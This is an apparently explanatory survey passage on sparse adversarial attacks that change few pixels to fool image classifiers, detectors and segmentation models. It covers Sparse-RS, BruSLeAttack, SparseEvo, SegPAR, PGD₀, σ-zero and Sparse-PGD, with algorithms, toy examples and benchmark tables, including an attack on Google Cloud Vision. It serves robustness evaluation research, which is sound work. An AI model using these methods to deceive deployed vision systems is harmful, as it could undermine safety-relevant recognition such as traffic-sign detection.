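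The number of pixels exchanged shrinks on a fixed schedule. In the untargeted ImageNet experiments, the attack exchanges a share α = 0.3/β of the support, where β rises in nine stages from 2 to 20. With k = 150 and a limit of 10,000 queries, it exchanges about 22 pixels at first, 11 after 50 queries, 6 after 1,000 and 2 after 8,000. With k = 50, it exchanges one pixel at a time from query 4,000 onwards. Croce and colleagues compare the schedule to the shrinking steps of gradient methods, which start with large steps to make fast progress and then use small ones to refine a good solution.

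### Why it helps to use the whole budget and to undo choices

Croce and colleagues change all k pixels from the start because they expect larger changes to cause an error sooner. This also lets the search detect interactions between pixels, because it tests each new pixel together with k − 1 others, whereas CornerSearch ranks pixels by testing each one alone. However, the result doesn't show how few pixels would have been enough.

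The four-pixel classifier, with margin m = 3 − 2a − b − c − 2bc, shows why it helps to be able to undo a choice. Suppose k = 2 and a simplified Sparse-RS turns every chosen pixel white. It starts from a and b, the pair that JSMA and the greedy searches reached but could not correct.

| Swap | New pair | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| c replaces a | b, c | −1 | success |
| d replaces a | b, d | 2 | rejected |
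| c replaces b | a, c | 0 | rejected, no improvement |
| d replaces b | a, d | 1 | rejected |

One of the four equally likely swaps succeeds, so finding it takes four steps on average. The search can't get stuck at any of the other pairs either. From a random starting pair, it needs 4.9 queries on average, including the first. On an image this small, testing the six pairs in random order takes fewer, 3.5 on average.

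On other classifiers, an attack that swaps one pixel at a time can get stuck. For example, if the margin is 5 − 2a − 2b − 6cd and the attack again starts from a and b, the margin is 1. Any single swap removes a or b without adding both c and d, which raises the margin to 3, so the attack rejects it. Exchanging both pixels for c and d at once lowers the margin to −1. The attack can make such jumps early in the schedule, when it exchanges many pixels at once, but it can't escape from a set like this one later, when it exchanges only one at a time.

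### How long random swaps should take

Random swaps can succeed even when a run tests only a tiny fraction of them. With k = 50 on an ImageNet photograph, there are about 20 million ways to exchange one pixel for another and set the new one to a corner of the RGB cube, and a run of 10,000 queries can test at most 0.05% of them. Croce and colleagues explain why so few can be enough, using a calculation for a linear model with d binary features.

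Suppose the attacker is satisfied with any k of the m most effective features. If i of the current k features already belong to this group, a single swap adds another with probability

(k − i)/k × (m − i)/(d − k).

The first factor is the chance of dropping a feature from outside the group, and the second is the chance of picking a new one from inside it. The expected wait for each improvement is one divided by this probability. Adding up the waits, starting with no effective features, gives

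E = (d − k) · k · Σᵢ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)), with i running from 0 to k − 1.

Random swaps find a good set of features much faster than they find the best one. For d = 1,024 and k = 10, finding exactly the ten best features takes about 15,700 queries on average, while testing every feature once would take only 1,024. If any ten of the best hundred will do, the average falls to about 320.

Croce and colleagues note that the result doesn't transfer directly to neural networks. Many networks are linear in a small neighbourhood of an image, but turning pixels from black to white usually moves the image out of that neighbourhood. The calculation also assumes that the features don't interact.

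### Results on ImageNet

Croce and colleagues attacked two networks, a VGG-16 with batch normalization and a ResNet-50, on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the robust error when each attack could change up to 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image. PGD₀ is the version of projected gradient descent for pixel budgets. The ADMM attack first looks for any successful perturbation and then reduces the number of changed pixels.

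| Attack | Uses | Queries or steps | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | scores | 10,000 | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD₀ | gradients | 2,000 steps | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch (100 photographs) | scores | 600,000 | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | scores | 10,000 | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| JSMA-CE with estimated gradients | scores | 10,000 | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| JSMA-CE | gradients | up to 50 steps | 42.6% | 39.6% |
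| ADMM | scores | 10,000 | 30.3% | 29.0% |

These figures include photographs that the networks got wrong without an attack, roughly 24% for VGG and 22% for ResNet. Sparse-RS succeeded on 97.6% and 94.6% of the rest.

PGD₀ did worse than Sparse-RS by 11 and 15 percentage points, even though it has full access to the gradients. It uses them poorly because of its projection to k pixels. Gradients can still be useful for sparse attacks, since the gradient-guided GRS does at least as well as Sparse-RS.

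Most photographs took very few queries.

| Goal and budget | Network | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error, k = 50 | VGG | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| Any error, k = 50 | ResNet | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| Any error, k = 150 | VGG | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| Any error, k = 150 | ResNet | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| Random target, k = 150 | VGG | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| Random target, k = 150 | ResNet | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

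With 150 pixels, the attack fooled each network on half of the photographs within 50 queries, while still in the first stage of its schedule. Those photographs needed little more than random coloured pixels and a few successful swaps. With 50 pixels, the mean query counts are much higher than the medians, partly because each failure counts as 10,000 queries. Failures account for about a third of the mean for VGG and almost half for ResNet.

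Targeted attacks used far more queries, with a limit of 100,000. White-box PGD₀ reached the random target on only 62.8% and 67.8% of photographs.

Sparse-RS had a smaller lead when the budget limited channel values instead of pixels. With 50 values, its robust error was 92.8% on VGG and 88.8% on ResNet, compared with 89.6% and 87.2% for PDPGD, a white-box attack. PDPGD did better in the targeted test with 150 values, with success rates of 92.8% and 94.2%, compared with 90.8% and 80.0% for Sparse-RS.

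### Models without usable gradients, and attacks with a fixed shape

Random search is especially useful when gradients exist but are impractical to compute. ABS, an MNIST classifier designed for robustness, runs 50 steps of gradient descent 1,000 times for each prediction, so differentiating through all of this is impractical. Earlier tests relied on the Pointwise Attack, which gave a robust error of 31% with 12 changed pixels. Sparse-RS raised this to 55%. On a second version of the model, Binary ABS, it raised the error from 23% to 51%. The test covered only 100 images, but the increases are large enough to show that tests with the older attack had overestimated the models' robustness.

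The method also adapts easily to other restrictions, because it only has to produce valid candidates. For malware, Croce and colleagues kept Grosse and colleagues' rule of only adding features. For adversarial patches, which confine all changes to one square, the search moves the square and recolours its contents. A 20 × 20 patch fooled VGG on 87.8% of photographs and ResNet on 79.5%. The patch contains 400 pixels but succeeded less often than the 50 scattered pixels in the main experiment, so being free to choose the positions evidently helped the attacker more than having more pixels.

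### Why did estimated gradients beat true ones?

JSMA-CE did better on both networks with estimated gradients than with exact ones. This may be because the two versions also search in different ways, since a noisy estimate is unlikely to be a better guide than the exact gradient.

The white-box version computes the gradient at the current image, finds the pixel with the largest gradient and sets each of its channels to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign. It repeats this until it has changed 50 pixels. Like the original JSMA, it adds pixels to a single set and never removes any.

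The black-box version always estimates the gradient at the original image. It adds random noise s to the image, subtracts the same noise in a second query, and adds

[L(x + ηs) − L(x − ηs)] / 2η · s

to its running estimate, where L is the loss and η is a small number. After every ten queries, it takes the 50 pixels that currently rank highest, changes them all in the original image and checks the label. It can therefore test up to 1,000 different sets of 50 pixels per photograph.

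The gradient estimate remains poor throughout. A photograph has 150,528 channel values, and 10,000 queries measure the slope in only 5,000 random directions. If the loss were linear, the final estimate would correlate at about 0.18 with the true gradient. The pixel ranking therefore keeps changing, and the attack tests many sets of pixels, mildly favoring those with large gradients.

The extra attempts probably explain most of the advantage. A fair test of the gradients would let the white-box version try 1,000 sets too, for example by drawing them at random from its highest-ranked pixels. Without such a test, the result is weak evidence about how exact and estimated gradients compare, but it suggests that an attacker shouldn't rely on a single ranking.

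### Learning which pixels to keep (BruSLeAttack)

Sparse-RS makes almost no use of rejected swaps. If removing a certain pixel has raised the loss five times, the attack is just as likely to try removing it a sixth time. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) uses this history to decide which pixels to keep.

Their attack first generates a random image in which every pixel has a corner colour. This image stays fixed, and the attack changes a pixel by copying its colour from there. Each pixel has one possible new colour instead of eight, so the search only has to decide which pixels to copy. The attack tests several random sets of k pixels and starts from the best one.

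For every pixel, it then counts the rounds in which the pixel has been part of the search and, among those, the rounds in which removing it did not lower the loss. The higher the ratio of the second count to the first, the more likely the pixel is to stay. (The printed formula for the second count refers to adding a pixel, but the text describes removal, which fits the purpose.) The attack uses the counts to update a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities, and draws the pixels to keep using the resulting probabilities.

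When choosing new pixels, it also favours those whose colour would change the most. A pixel's weight is the average absolute change over the three channels, so turning a black pixel white gives a weight of 1 and turning it blue gives 1/3. As in Sparse-RS, the number of exchanged pixels shrinks over time and the attack accepts a new set only if the loss falls.

Vo and colleagues compared the two methods mainly on targeted attacks, which need more queries. The Vision Transformer in the table is a network that relates distant parts of an image to each other from its first layers.

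| Model and goal | Pixels | Queries | Success, Sparse-RS | Success, BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | 200 | 10,000 | 79.1% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | 500 | 4,000 | 69.3% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | 500 | 10,000 | 94.3% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet Vision Transformer, targeted | 500 | 10,000 | 74.3% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, untargeted | 20 | 5,000 | 66.4% | 72.4% |
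| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, targeted | 10 | 500 | 66.3% | 68.2% |

BruSLeAttack beat Sparse-RS in every comparison. Its lead was largest with many pixels and few queries, and mostly disappeared on the ResNet-50 once Sparse-RS had more queries. On two adversarially trained ImageNet models, with 100 pixels and 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.4 and 2.0 percentage points more than Sparse-RS.

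The fixed colours don't explain the improvement. When Vo and colleagues gave Sparse-RS the same kind of colour image, its success rate with 500 pixels and 4,000 queries fell from 69.3% to 67.3%. They attribute the improvement to learning which pixels to change. However, this version of Sparse-RS also lacked the preference for large colour changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from learning.

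They also attacked Google Cloud Vision with 250 pixels and 5,000 queries per image. BruSLeAttack reached the chosen target on every example image, while Sparse-RS failed on four. *Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026) still described BruSLeAttack as the state-of-the-art score-based sparse attack and used it to test defences. Sparse-RS also remained in use, for example as part of sparse-AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

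### Searching with labels alone (SparseEvo)

Neither attack works if the model returns only a label. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022) get round this in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* with an attack called SparseEvo. It starts with an image that already fools the model, then restores as many original pixels as it can. It uses the label to check whether the image is still misclassified, and it can calculate the distance to the original without a query.

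For a targeted attack, the starting image is a photograph of the target class. For an untargeted attack, it is the original image with enough random noise added to cause a misclassification. A candidate is a list of zeros and ones, where 1 means a pixel comes from the starting image and 0 means it keeps its original value.

SparseEvo keeps ten candidates. In each round it mixes two random candidates, taking each entry from one or the other, and restores the original value of every pixel in the best candidate that is 0 in the mixture. It then restores a small random share of the remaining changed pixels and queries the model. If the result still has the desired wrong label and is closer to the original than the worst of the ten, it replaces that candidate. SparseEvo measures closeness by l2 distance, which Vo and colleagues found to work better than l1.

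Every new candidate changes only pixels that the best candidate so far already changes, so the search can drop pixels but never add new ones. Sparse-RS can do both with each swap.

SparseEvo made a model classify a traffic light as a street sign by changing 78 of 50,176 pixels. In untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, it changed a median of about 40 pixels after 5,000 queries. In targeted attacks, the median was about 380 pixels after 20,000 queries, compared with about 310 for white-box PGD₀. The Pointwise Attack, which also uses only labels, still had more than 99% of the pixels changed after 20,000 queries. It restores one colour channel at a time, which is far too slow for a large photograph.

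Access to the model's scores still makes the task much easier. The later paper *BruSLeAttack* reports that its score-based attack clearly outperformed SparseEvo, which uses only the predicted label, on targeted ImageNet attacks while making half as many queries.

### Rewards for attacking detectors and segmentation models (RFPAR and SegPAR)

An image classifier returns one label, but an object detector finds many objects and a segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. An attacker targeting a detector or segmentation model can measure progress by counting how many of these outputs have changed, even without scores.

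RFPAR, a 2024 attack on classifiers and detectors, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a high reward. The agent is a small neural network that takes the image as input and proposes which pixels to change and their new colours. The attack stores the image with the highest reward. When the reward stops improving, it resets the agent and starts a new round from the stored image, adding to the changes already made.

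In *SegPAR*, Song, Go and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to segmentation models that return only labels. They argue that an agent that takes the whole image as input uses too many queries on a few easy regions. SegPAR therefore divides the image into the regions that the model originally assigned to each class, such as "road" or "person". The agent takes a crop around each region as input, gives every pixel in the region a probability, and uses these probabilities to sample which pixels to change. It sets each colour channel of those pixels to its minimum or maximum, so the new colours are again corners of the colour cube.

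SegPAR also uses a different reward. The standard reward counts every pixel whose label differs from the previous round. Song and colleagues' "discrepancy" reward instead compares each label with the model's original prediction. It adds 1 for each newly wrong pixel, subtracts 1 for each that returns to its original class and ignores the rest. Suppose a change makes 100 pixels wrong for the first time, returns 40 others to their original class and moves 30 from one wrong class to another. The standard reward is 170, while the discrepancy reward is 60, which is the actual increase in wrong pixels.

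The measure of damage is the mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region, divided by the number in at least one of them. The results are then averaged over the classes, and a perfect prediction scores 1. The table shows the scores for PSPNet, a convolutional segmentation model, on 100 images from each of three collections. The attacks could make at most 1,000 queries and aimed to change about 5% of the pixels.

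| Attack | Cityscapes | ADE20K | VOC2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.793 | 0.380 | 0.860 |
| SparseEvo | 0.246 | 0.139 | 0.488 |
| RFPAR, standard reward | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.529 |
| Sparse-RS, standard reward | 0.153 | 0.121 | 0.536 |
| Sparse-RS, discrepancy reward | 0.139 | 0.092 | 0.304 |
| SegPAR | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.240 |

On Cityscapes street scenes, SegPAR reduced the score from 0.793 to 0.057 by changing 3.5% of the pixels, about 35 times the share that Sparse-RS changed when attacking ImageNet classifiers with k = 50. Two transformer-based models kept higher scores under attack, 0.341 and 0.481.

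Much of SegPAR's advantage on ADE20K comes from its reward. With the same reward, Sparse-RS almost matched SegPAR there despite having no trained agent, though it changed 4.8% of the pixels and SegPAR only 3.1%. On Cityscapes, the reward alone helped Sparse-RS only slightly and left RFPAR with a worse score of 0.171, so SegPAR's separate search of each class region probably matters more on those larger images.

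## Attacks that start with many changed pixels and reduce them

An attacker can also change enough of the image to make the model err, then restore every pixel that doesn't have to change for the error to persist. SparseEvo does this using only the model's predicted labels. With access to gradients, causing the error is easy because gradient methods work well when they can change every pixel a little, but making the changes sparse is difficult.

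The four-pixel classifier, with margin m = 3 − 2a − b − c − 2bc, shows what an attacker can gain from this direction. With all four pixels white, the margin is −3. Restoring one pixel to black gives these margins:

| Restored pixel | Margin |
|---|---|
| a | −1 |
| b | 0 |
| c | 0 |
| d | −3 |

The attacker restores d, which has no effect, and then a. Pixels b and c are still white, and the margin is −1. Restoring either one would undo the error, so the search stops at this two-pixel solution. JSMA and the greedy searches missed it because they tested b and c while both were still black, whereas this search starts with both white, so every test includes their interaction.

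Greedily restoring pixels can also leave more of them changed than necessary. Suppose the margin is 4 − 8a − 4b − 4c + 5ab + 5ac, where each variable is 1 if its pixel is white and 0 if it is restored. With all three pixels white, the margin is −2. Restoring a lowers it to −4, while restoring b or c lowers it only to −3, so a greedy search restores a. Restoring b or c next would raise the margin to 0, so the search stops with two changed pixels. Whitening a alone would have been enough, with a margin of −4.

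### Four early attacks

Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack solves a series of l2 problems. In each, it minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where δ is the change to the image x, c is a weight, and f is a loss that stays positive until the attack succeeds. The solution usually changes many pixels slightly. The attack then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f, which estimates how much that change contributes to the error. It freezes the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value and solves the problem again with the remaining pixels. When it can no longer cause an error, it returns the last solution that worked.

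On the four-pixel classifier, the smallest l2 change that brings the margin to zero is spread over three pixels:

| Pixel | Change | Slope of the margin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.54 | −2 | 1.08 |
| b | 0.60 | −2.2 | 1.32 |
| c | 0.60 | −2.2 | 1.32 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attack freezes d, then a, which leaves the correct pair. Because b and c are already grey, their slopes include part of the interaction. The attack is slow because it runs a full optimization in every round. It also never unfreezes a pixel.

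The Pointwise Attack needs no gradients. It adds enough random noise to make the model misclassify the image, then restores the original values one at a time, keeping each restoration if the model still misclassifies the image. It stops when it can't restore any more. The result depends on the order in which it tries the values, so a smaller set of changes may still exist. Croce and Hein therefore restarted the attack ten times.

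SparseFool replaces the l0 distance with the l1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. It finds a nearby point on the decision boundary, where the model's prediction switches, and treats the boundary there as flat, which makes the smallest l1 change that crosses it easy to find. The attack first changes the value with the steepest slope. If that value reaches its limit before the image crosses the boundary, the attack moves on to the next steepest. This usually leaves most values unchanged. Because real boundaries are curved, SparseFool may have to repeat the procedure from its new position.

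GreedyFool changes pixels, using the gradient to help choose them, until the model misclassifies the image. It then tries to undo the changes that are no longer needed. This second stage lets it correct poor early choices, which JSMA cannot do.

Neither SparseFool nor GreedyFool has a fixed limit on how many pixels it changes. Zhong and Liu report that both become much weaker when a tester cuts their results down to a set number of pixels. With its changes cut to 20 pixels, SparseFool left a standard CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 17.5%, and ten models trained to resist l∞, l2 or l1 attacks with 49–65%. These figures are a poor measure of how many changed pixels the models can withstand, because a change that needs 30 pixels to work will often fail with only 20 of them.

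### PGD₀ keeps the pixels with the largest gain

PGD₀ imposes the budget after every step. Croce and Hein first move the whole image along the gradient of the cross-entropy L:

y = x′ + η · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,

where x′ is the current image, η is the step size, and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The result y usually differs from the original image x everywhere, and some of its values may lie outside the valid range from 0 to 1. The projection then looks for the valid image closest to y that differs from x in at most k pixels.

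Finding this image takes no trial and error. Let z be y with every value clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The gain of pixel i is

φᵢ = Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² − Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − zᵢⱼ)²,

where j runs over the colour channels. The first sum is the pixel's squared distance from y if it keeps its original value, and the second is the distance that remains if it takes the clipped value. PGD₀ gives the k pixels with the largest gains their clipped values and resets all the others.

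The example below uses grey pixels, which have only one channel.

| Original value | Value after the step | Clipped value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1 | 4 − 1.44 = 2.56 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 1 | 4 − 3.61 = 0.39 |

The last two pixels have the same gradient, but the one at 0.9 can hardly get any brighter, so its gain is much smaller. Taylor JSMA makes a similar correction by multiplying each derivative by how much the pixel can still change.

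The projection is exact, so PGD₀'s weakness must come from discarding the changes to pixels outside the chosen set after every step.

Croce and Hein recommended PGD₀ as a fast alternative to CornerSearch, and ran it for 20 steps with ten restarts. More steps and restarts make it stronger but remove its speed advantage. Zhong and Liu used 300 steps and five restarts, and ran both an untargeted version and versions aimed at nine target classes. When allowed to change 20 pixels, this attack reduced the standard CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy to 0.4%, but left the ten robust models at 17–40%. It took 750 minutes on 1,000 images, compared with 604 for CornerSearch.

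### σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth function

The number of changed values has no useful gradient. It stays the same while a change shrinks from 1 to 0.01, and drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. Cinà and colleagues replace it with

l̂0(δ) = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where σ is a small constant, 0.001 by default. Each term is close to 1 for a large change and falls smoothly to 0 as the change disappears.

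| Size of the change | Contribution to the count | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The slope shows how strongly the function pushes a change towards zero. It pushes strongly on small changes and barely on large ones. This suits a sparse attack, where a large change counts no more than a medium one. The l1 distance pushes equally on every change, so it also shrinks the large changes that an attack may need.

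σ-zero minimizes

L(x + δ) + l̂0(δ) / d,

where d is the number of values in the image. The loss L is 0 if the model errs. Otherwise it is the margin plus 1. Dividing by d keeps the second term below 1, so any successful attack scores better than any failed one, however many values it changes. Carlini and Wagner's method has to find a good weight c for every image, but this objective needs no such weight.

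σ-zero starts from the unaltered image, not from one with many changed pixels, but its first step can change every value. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Move the image against this gradient by a step size η, which starts at 1 and shrinks during the run, and clip it to the valid range.
3. Reset every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero.
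4. Raise τ by 0.01η if the model now errs, and lower it by the same amount if it doesn't.
5. Save the image if it fools the model with fewer changed values than any before.

The threshold starts at 0.3. In the first step, nothing has changed yet, so the smooth count has zero slope and the margin alone determines the direction. The attack keeps the values whose gradient is at least 30% of the largest, provided they have room to move that far.

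Once the model misclassifies the image, L is flat, so only the smooth count affects the update. Suppose two changes remain, of sizes 0.35 and 1, with a step size of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.3. The count's slope is about 23 times steeper at 0.35 than at 1, so after the division in step 1, the smaller change shrinks by the full 0.1 and the larger one by only 0.004. The smaller change is now 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the attack sets it to zero. If the model then classifies the image correctly again, L becomes positive and the attack goes back to lowering the margin.

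This rule removes the smallest changes, which are not always the least useful. On the four-pixel classifier, the first step turns pixel a white and pixels b and c mid-grey, which gives a margin of −0.5. The next step restores b and c because their changes are smaller, although changing b and c alone would have been enough.

Cinà and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately. The table shows their results on one robust CIFAR-10 model, with changes counted in channel values instead of pixels.

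| Version | Success with at most 50 changed values | Median changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 73.0% | 32 |
| Threshold doesn't adapt | 71.7% | 32 |
| Gradient not divided by its largest entry | 39.8% | 65 |
| Neither adaptation nor division | 13.2% | 505 |
| No threshold | 13.0% | 3,070 |

Without a threshold, the attack changes almost all 3,072 values, many of them by tiny amounts, so the smooth count alone doesn't make the changes sparse. Adapting the threshold helps much less than having one, though it matters more when the attack doesn't rescale its gradient. Cinà and colleagues say that adapting the threshold also makes the initial settings less important.

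### σ-zero's own results

The closest competitor to σ-zero in Cinà and colleagues' tests was the Brendel and Bethge attack. It starts from a different image, which the model already assigns to another class, and follows the decision boundary towards the original image. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) is quicker and starts from the original image, as σ-zero does. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps in these tests.

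| Model | σ-zero, median values | FMN, median values | Brendel and Bethge, median values | σ-zero, seconds | Brendel and Bethge, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust to l∞ changes | 11 | 26 | 16 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to l1 changes | 32 | 52 | 34 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-18 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 1.2 | 231.7 |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 23 | 58 | 31 | 5.7 | 178.1 |

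σ-zero needed the fewest changes on all four models, and on ImageNet it was 30 to 200 times faster than the Brendel and Bethge attack. FMN was slightly faster than σ-zero but needed about twice as many changes on most of them.

The medians make the models look more fragile than they are, because an image that the model misclassifies without an attack counts as needing zero changes. One robust ImageNet model has a median of 3, but its ordinary accuracy is 62.56%. About 37% of all images therefore count as zero, and the median is 3 because about a fifth of the correctly classified images need three or fewer changes. The comparison between attacks is still fair, since the same images count as zero for all of them.

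Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks, stopping it as soon as it met the budget. It had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 configurations in their main comparison. With a budget of 100 channel values, it fooled the standard ImageNet model on 99.7% of images, compared with 95.4% for the better version of Sparse-PGD and 89.3% for Sparse-RS. On XCiT, a transformer-based network, the rates were 78.8%, 66.3% and 45.9%. However, Sparse-PGD ran for only 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS for 2,000 queries, a tenth and a fifth of what their developers normally use. σ-zero therefore makes fast progress, but these results don't establish whether it would stay ahead in a longer run.

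### Sparse-PGD separates positions from values

Sparse-PGD deals directly with the way PGD₀ loses its progress. Zhong and Liu write the change to an image as

δ = p ⊙ M,

where p contains a possible change for every pixel, M is a mask with a 1 for each pixel in use and a 0 for every other, and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. They took this split from an earlier attack called SAIF but update the two parts differently.

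A mask of zeros and ones can't move gradually, so Sparse-PGD also keeps a score uᵢ for each pixel. The k pixels with the highest scores form the mask. At every step, the attack updates the scores and the changes:

u ← u + β · ∇ᵤL / ‖∇ᵤL‖₂

p ← clip(p + α · sign(∇ₚL))

Here α and β are step sizes, and the clipping keeps the altered pixels within the valid range. With α = 0.25, a value can cross its whole range in four steps.

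A pixel outside the mask keeps its score, which can rise over many steps until the pixel is among the top k.

Computing ∇ᵤL requires an approximation, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask as it is. Zhong and Liu calculate the gradient as if the mask were sigmoid(u), a smooth function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. For pixel i this gives

∂L/∂uᵢ = sigmoid′(uᵢ) · Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂δᵢⱼ.

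The sum estimates how much the loss would rise if the pixel changed by pᵢ. The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect which pixels rank highest at any moment. It only slows updates to very high and very low scores.

### Two gradients for the values

The values of unused pixels also matter because they affect the sum. Suppose a grey pixel has an original value of 0.4 and the loss rises by 2 per unit of brightness. If the pixel's stored change is −0.3, the sum is −0.6 and its score falls. If the stored change were +0.6, the sum would be 1.2 and the score would rise. A useful pixel may therefore stay out of the mask because its stored change has the wrong sign.

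Sparse-PGD comes in two versions that differ in how they compute the gradient for p:

- the projected version uses ∇δL ⊙ M, which is zero for every pixel outside the mask
- the unprojected version uses ∇δL ⊙ sigmoid(u), which can be nonzero everywhere.

The update uses only the sign of this gradient, and multiplying by a sigmoid doesn't change the sign because a sigmoid is always positive. In practice, the projected version adjusts only the k pixels in use, which improves the current solution. The unprojected version adjusts all pixels, so it also prepares pixels that may be selected later. But it relies on gradients at the unused pixels' original values, which may be misleading for large changes.

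Neither version is better on every model. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports tests of both from November 2026. With 50 pixels, the projected version reduced a standard ImageNet model's robust accuracy to 3.7%, while the unprojected version reduced it to 21.9%. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against l2 attacks, the unprojected version was slightly stronger, reducing robust accuracy to 5.8% with 20 pixels, compared with 6.3% for the projected version.

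### Redrawing the mask

The scores can change for many steps without changing which k pixels rank highest. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row and the model still classifies the image correctly, Sparse-PGD replaces all the scores with new random ones. It keeps p, so the newly selected pixels start with the values the search has already given them.

Zhong and Liu added the parts one at a time, starting from PGD₀ without restarts. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained against l1 attacks, with a budget of 20 pixels.

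| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD₀ without restarts | 49.4% |
| With separate mask and values | 58.0% |
| With continuous scores as well | 33.9% |
| With random redraws as well | 18.1% |

Separating the mask from the values weakened the attack until each pixel also had a score that could build up. The redraws then cut the remaining robust accuracy by almost half, which suggests that following the gradient from a single starting point often leads to a poor set of pixels.

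Drawing new scores doesn't help if the mask keeps changing without improving, because the attack only draws them after keeping the same mask for three steps. On the four-pixel classifier, suppose the mask contains a and b and all the stored changes are white. The slopes of the margin are −2 for a, −1 for b and −3 for c, so c's score rises fastest and c replaces b. The slopes of b and c then switch, and b replaces c. The mask can keep alternating while a always stays in it, as in PGD with long steps. Whether this happens depends on the starting scores. If b and c start with the highest scores, the attack succeeds as soon as both pixels are bright enough.

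### Sparse-PGD's own results

The next table shows the robust accuracy of four of Zhong and Liu's CIFAR-10 models against attacks that can change up to 20 pixels. In the last column, an image counts as broken if Sparse-RS or either version of Sparse-PGD breaks it.

| Model | PGD₀ | SAIF | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
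| Trained against l∞ attacks | 25.2% | 40.4% | 9.0% | 15.6% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Trained against l2 attacks | 22.5% | 49.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Trained against l1 attacks | 39.8% | 55.6% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 16.9% |

Sparse-PGD was far stronger than the older gradient attacks. It also beat Sparse-RS on the models trained against l2 and l1 attacks. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, did best on the models trained against l∞ attacks, and Zhong and Liu attribute this to gradient masking. They tuned the settings of Sparse-RS, which made it stronger than the published version.

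Sparse-PGD had a large lead over Sparse-RS when the attacks ran for fewer than about 1,000 steps. Part of that lead comes from counting one Sparse-PGD step as equal to one Sparse-RS query, although only the Sparse-PGD step includes a backward pass. On larger images, the lead could be large even in full runs. When the attacks could change 600 pixels on traffic signs enlarged to 224 × 224, both versions of Sparse-PGD reduced a standard model's robust accuracy to 0.3%, while Sparse-RS reduced it to 18.0%.

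Images altered by Sparse-PGD also fooled other models more often than images altered by Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu created the images on a standard CIFAR-10 VGG-11 and tested them on a ResNet-18. The projected version of Sparse-PGD succeeded on 43.9% of them, and Sparse-RS on 28.4%.

Sparse-PGD can also change whole rows, patches or other shapes. It keeps one score for each possible position of the shape, and the mask covers every pixel of the selected shapes. Changing one row of 32 pixels reduced a standard CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy to 1.0%, compared with 22.5% for a version of Sparse-RS adapted to rows. Zhong and Liu also placed a faint letter "A" on larger photographs, covering 1,747 pixels and changing each value by at most 8/255. The combined attacks reduced a standard model's accuracy from 83.0% to 2.0%.

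### sparse-AutoAttack and its cost

Since Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS fail on different images, Zhong and Liu combine them in sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, with up to 10,000 steps each. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The name comes from AutoAttack, an older combination of attacks for l∞ and l2 budgets.

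Combining the three attacks can be clearly stronger than using the best one alone. With 10 pixels on one CIFAR-10 model trained against l2 attacks, robust accuracy was 47.1%, 48.2% and 47.9% under the individual attacks and 43.1% under all three together, so each attack missed some images that another broke.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures computation in units of 10,000 forward passes per image and counts each backward pass as two forward passes.

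| Attack | Forward passes per step | Backward passes per step | Units for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sparse-RS | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| sparse-AutoAttack | | | up to 7 |

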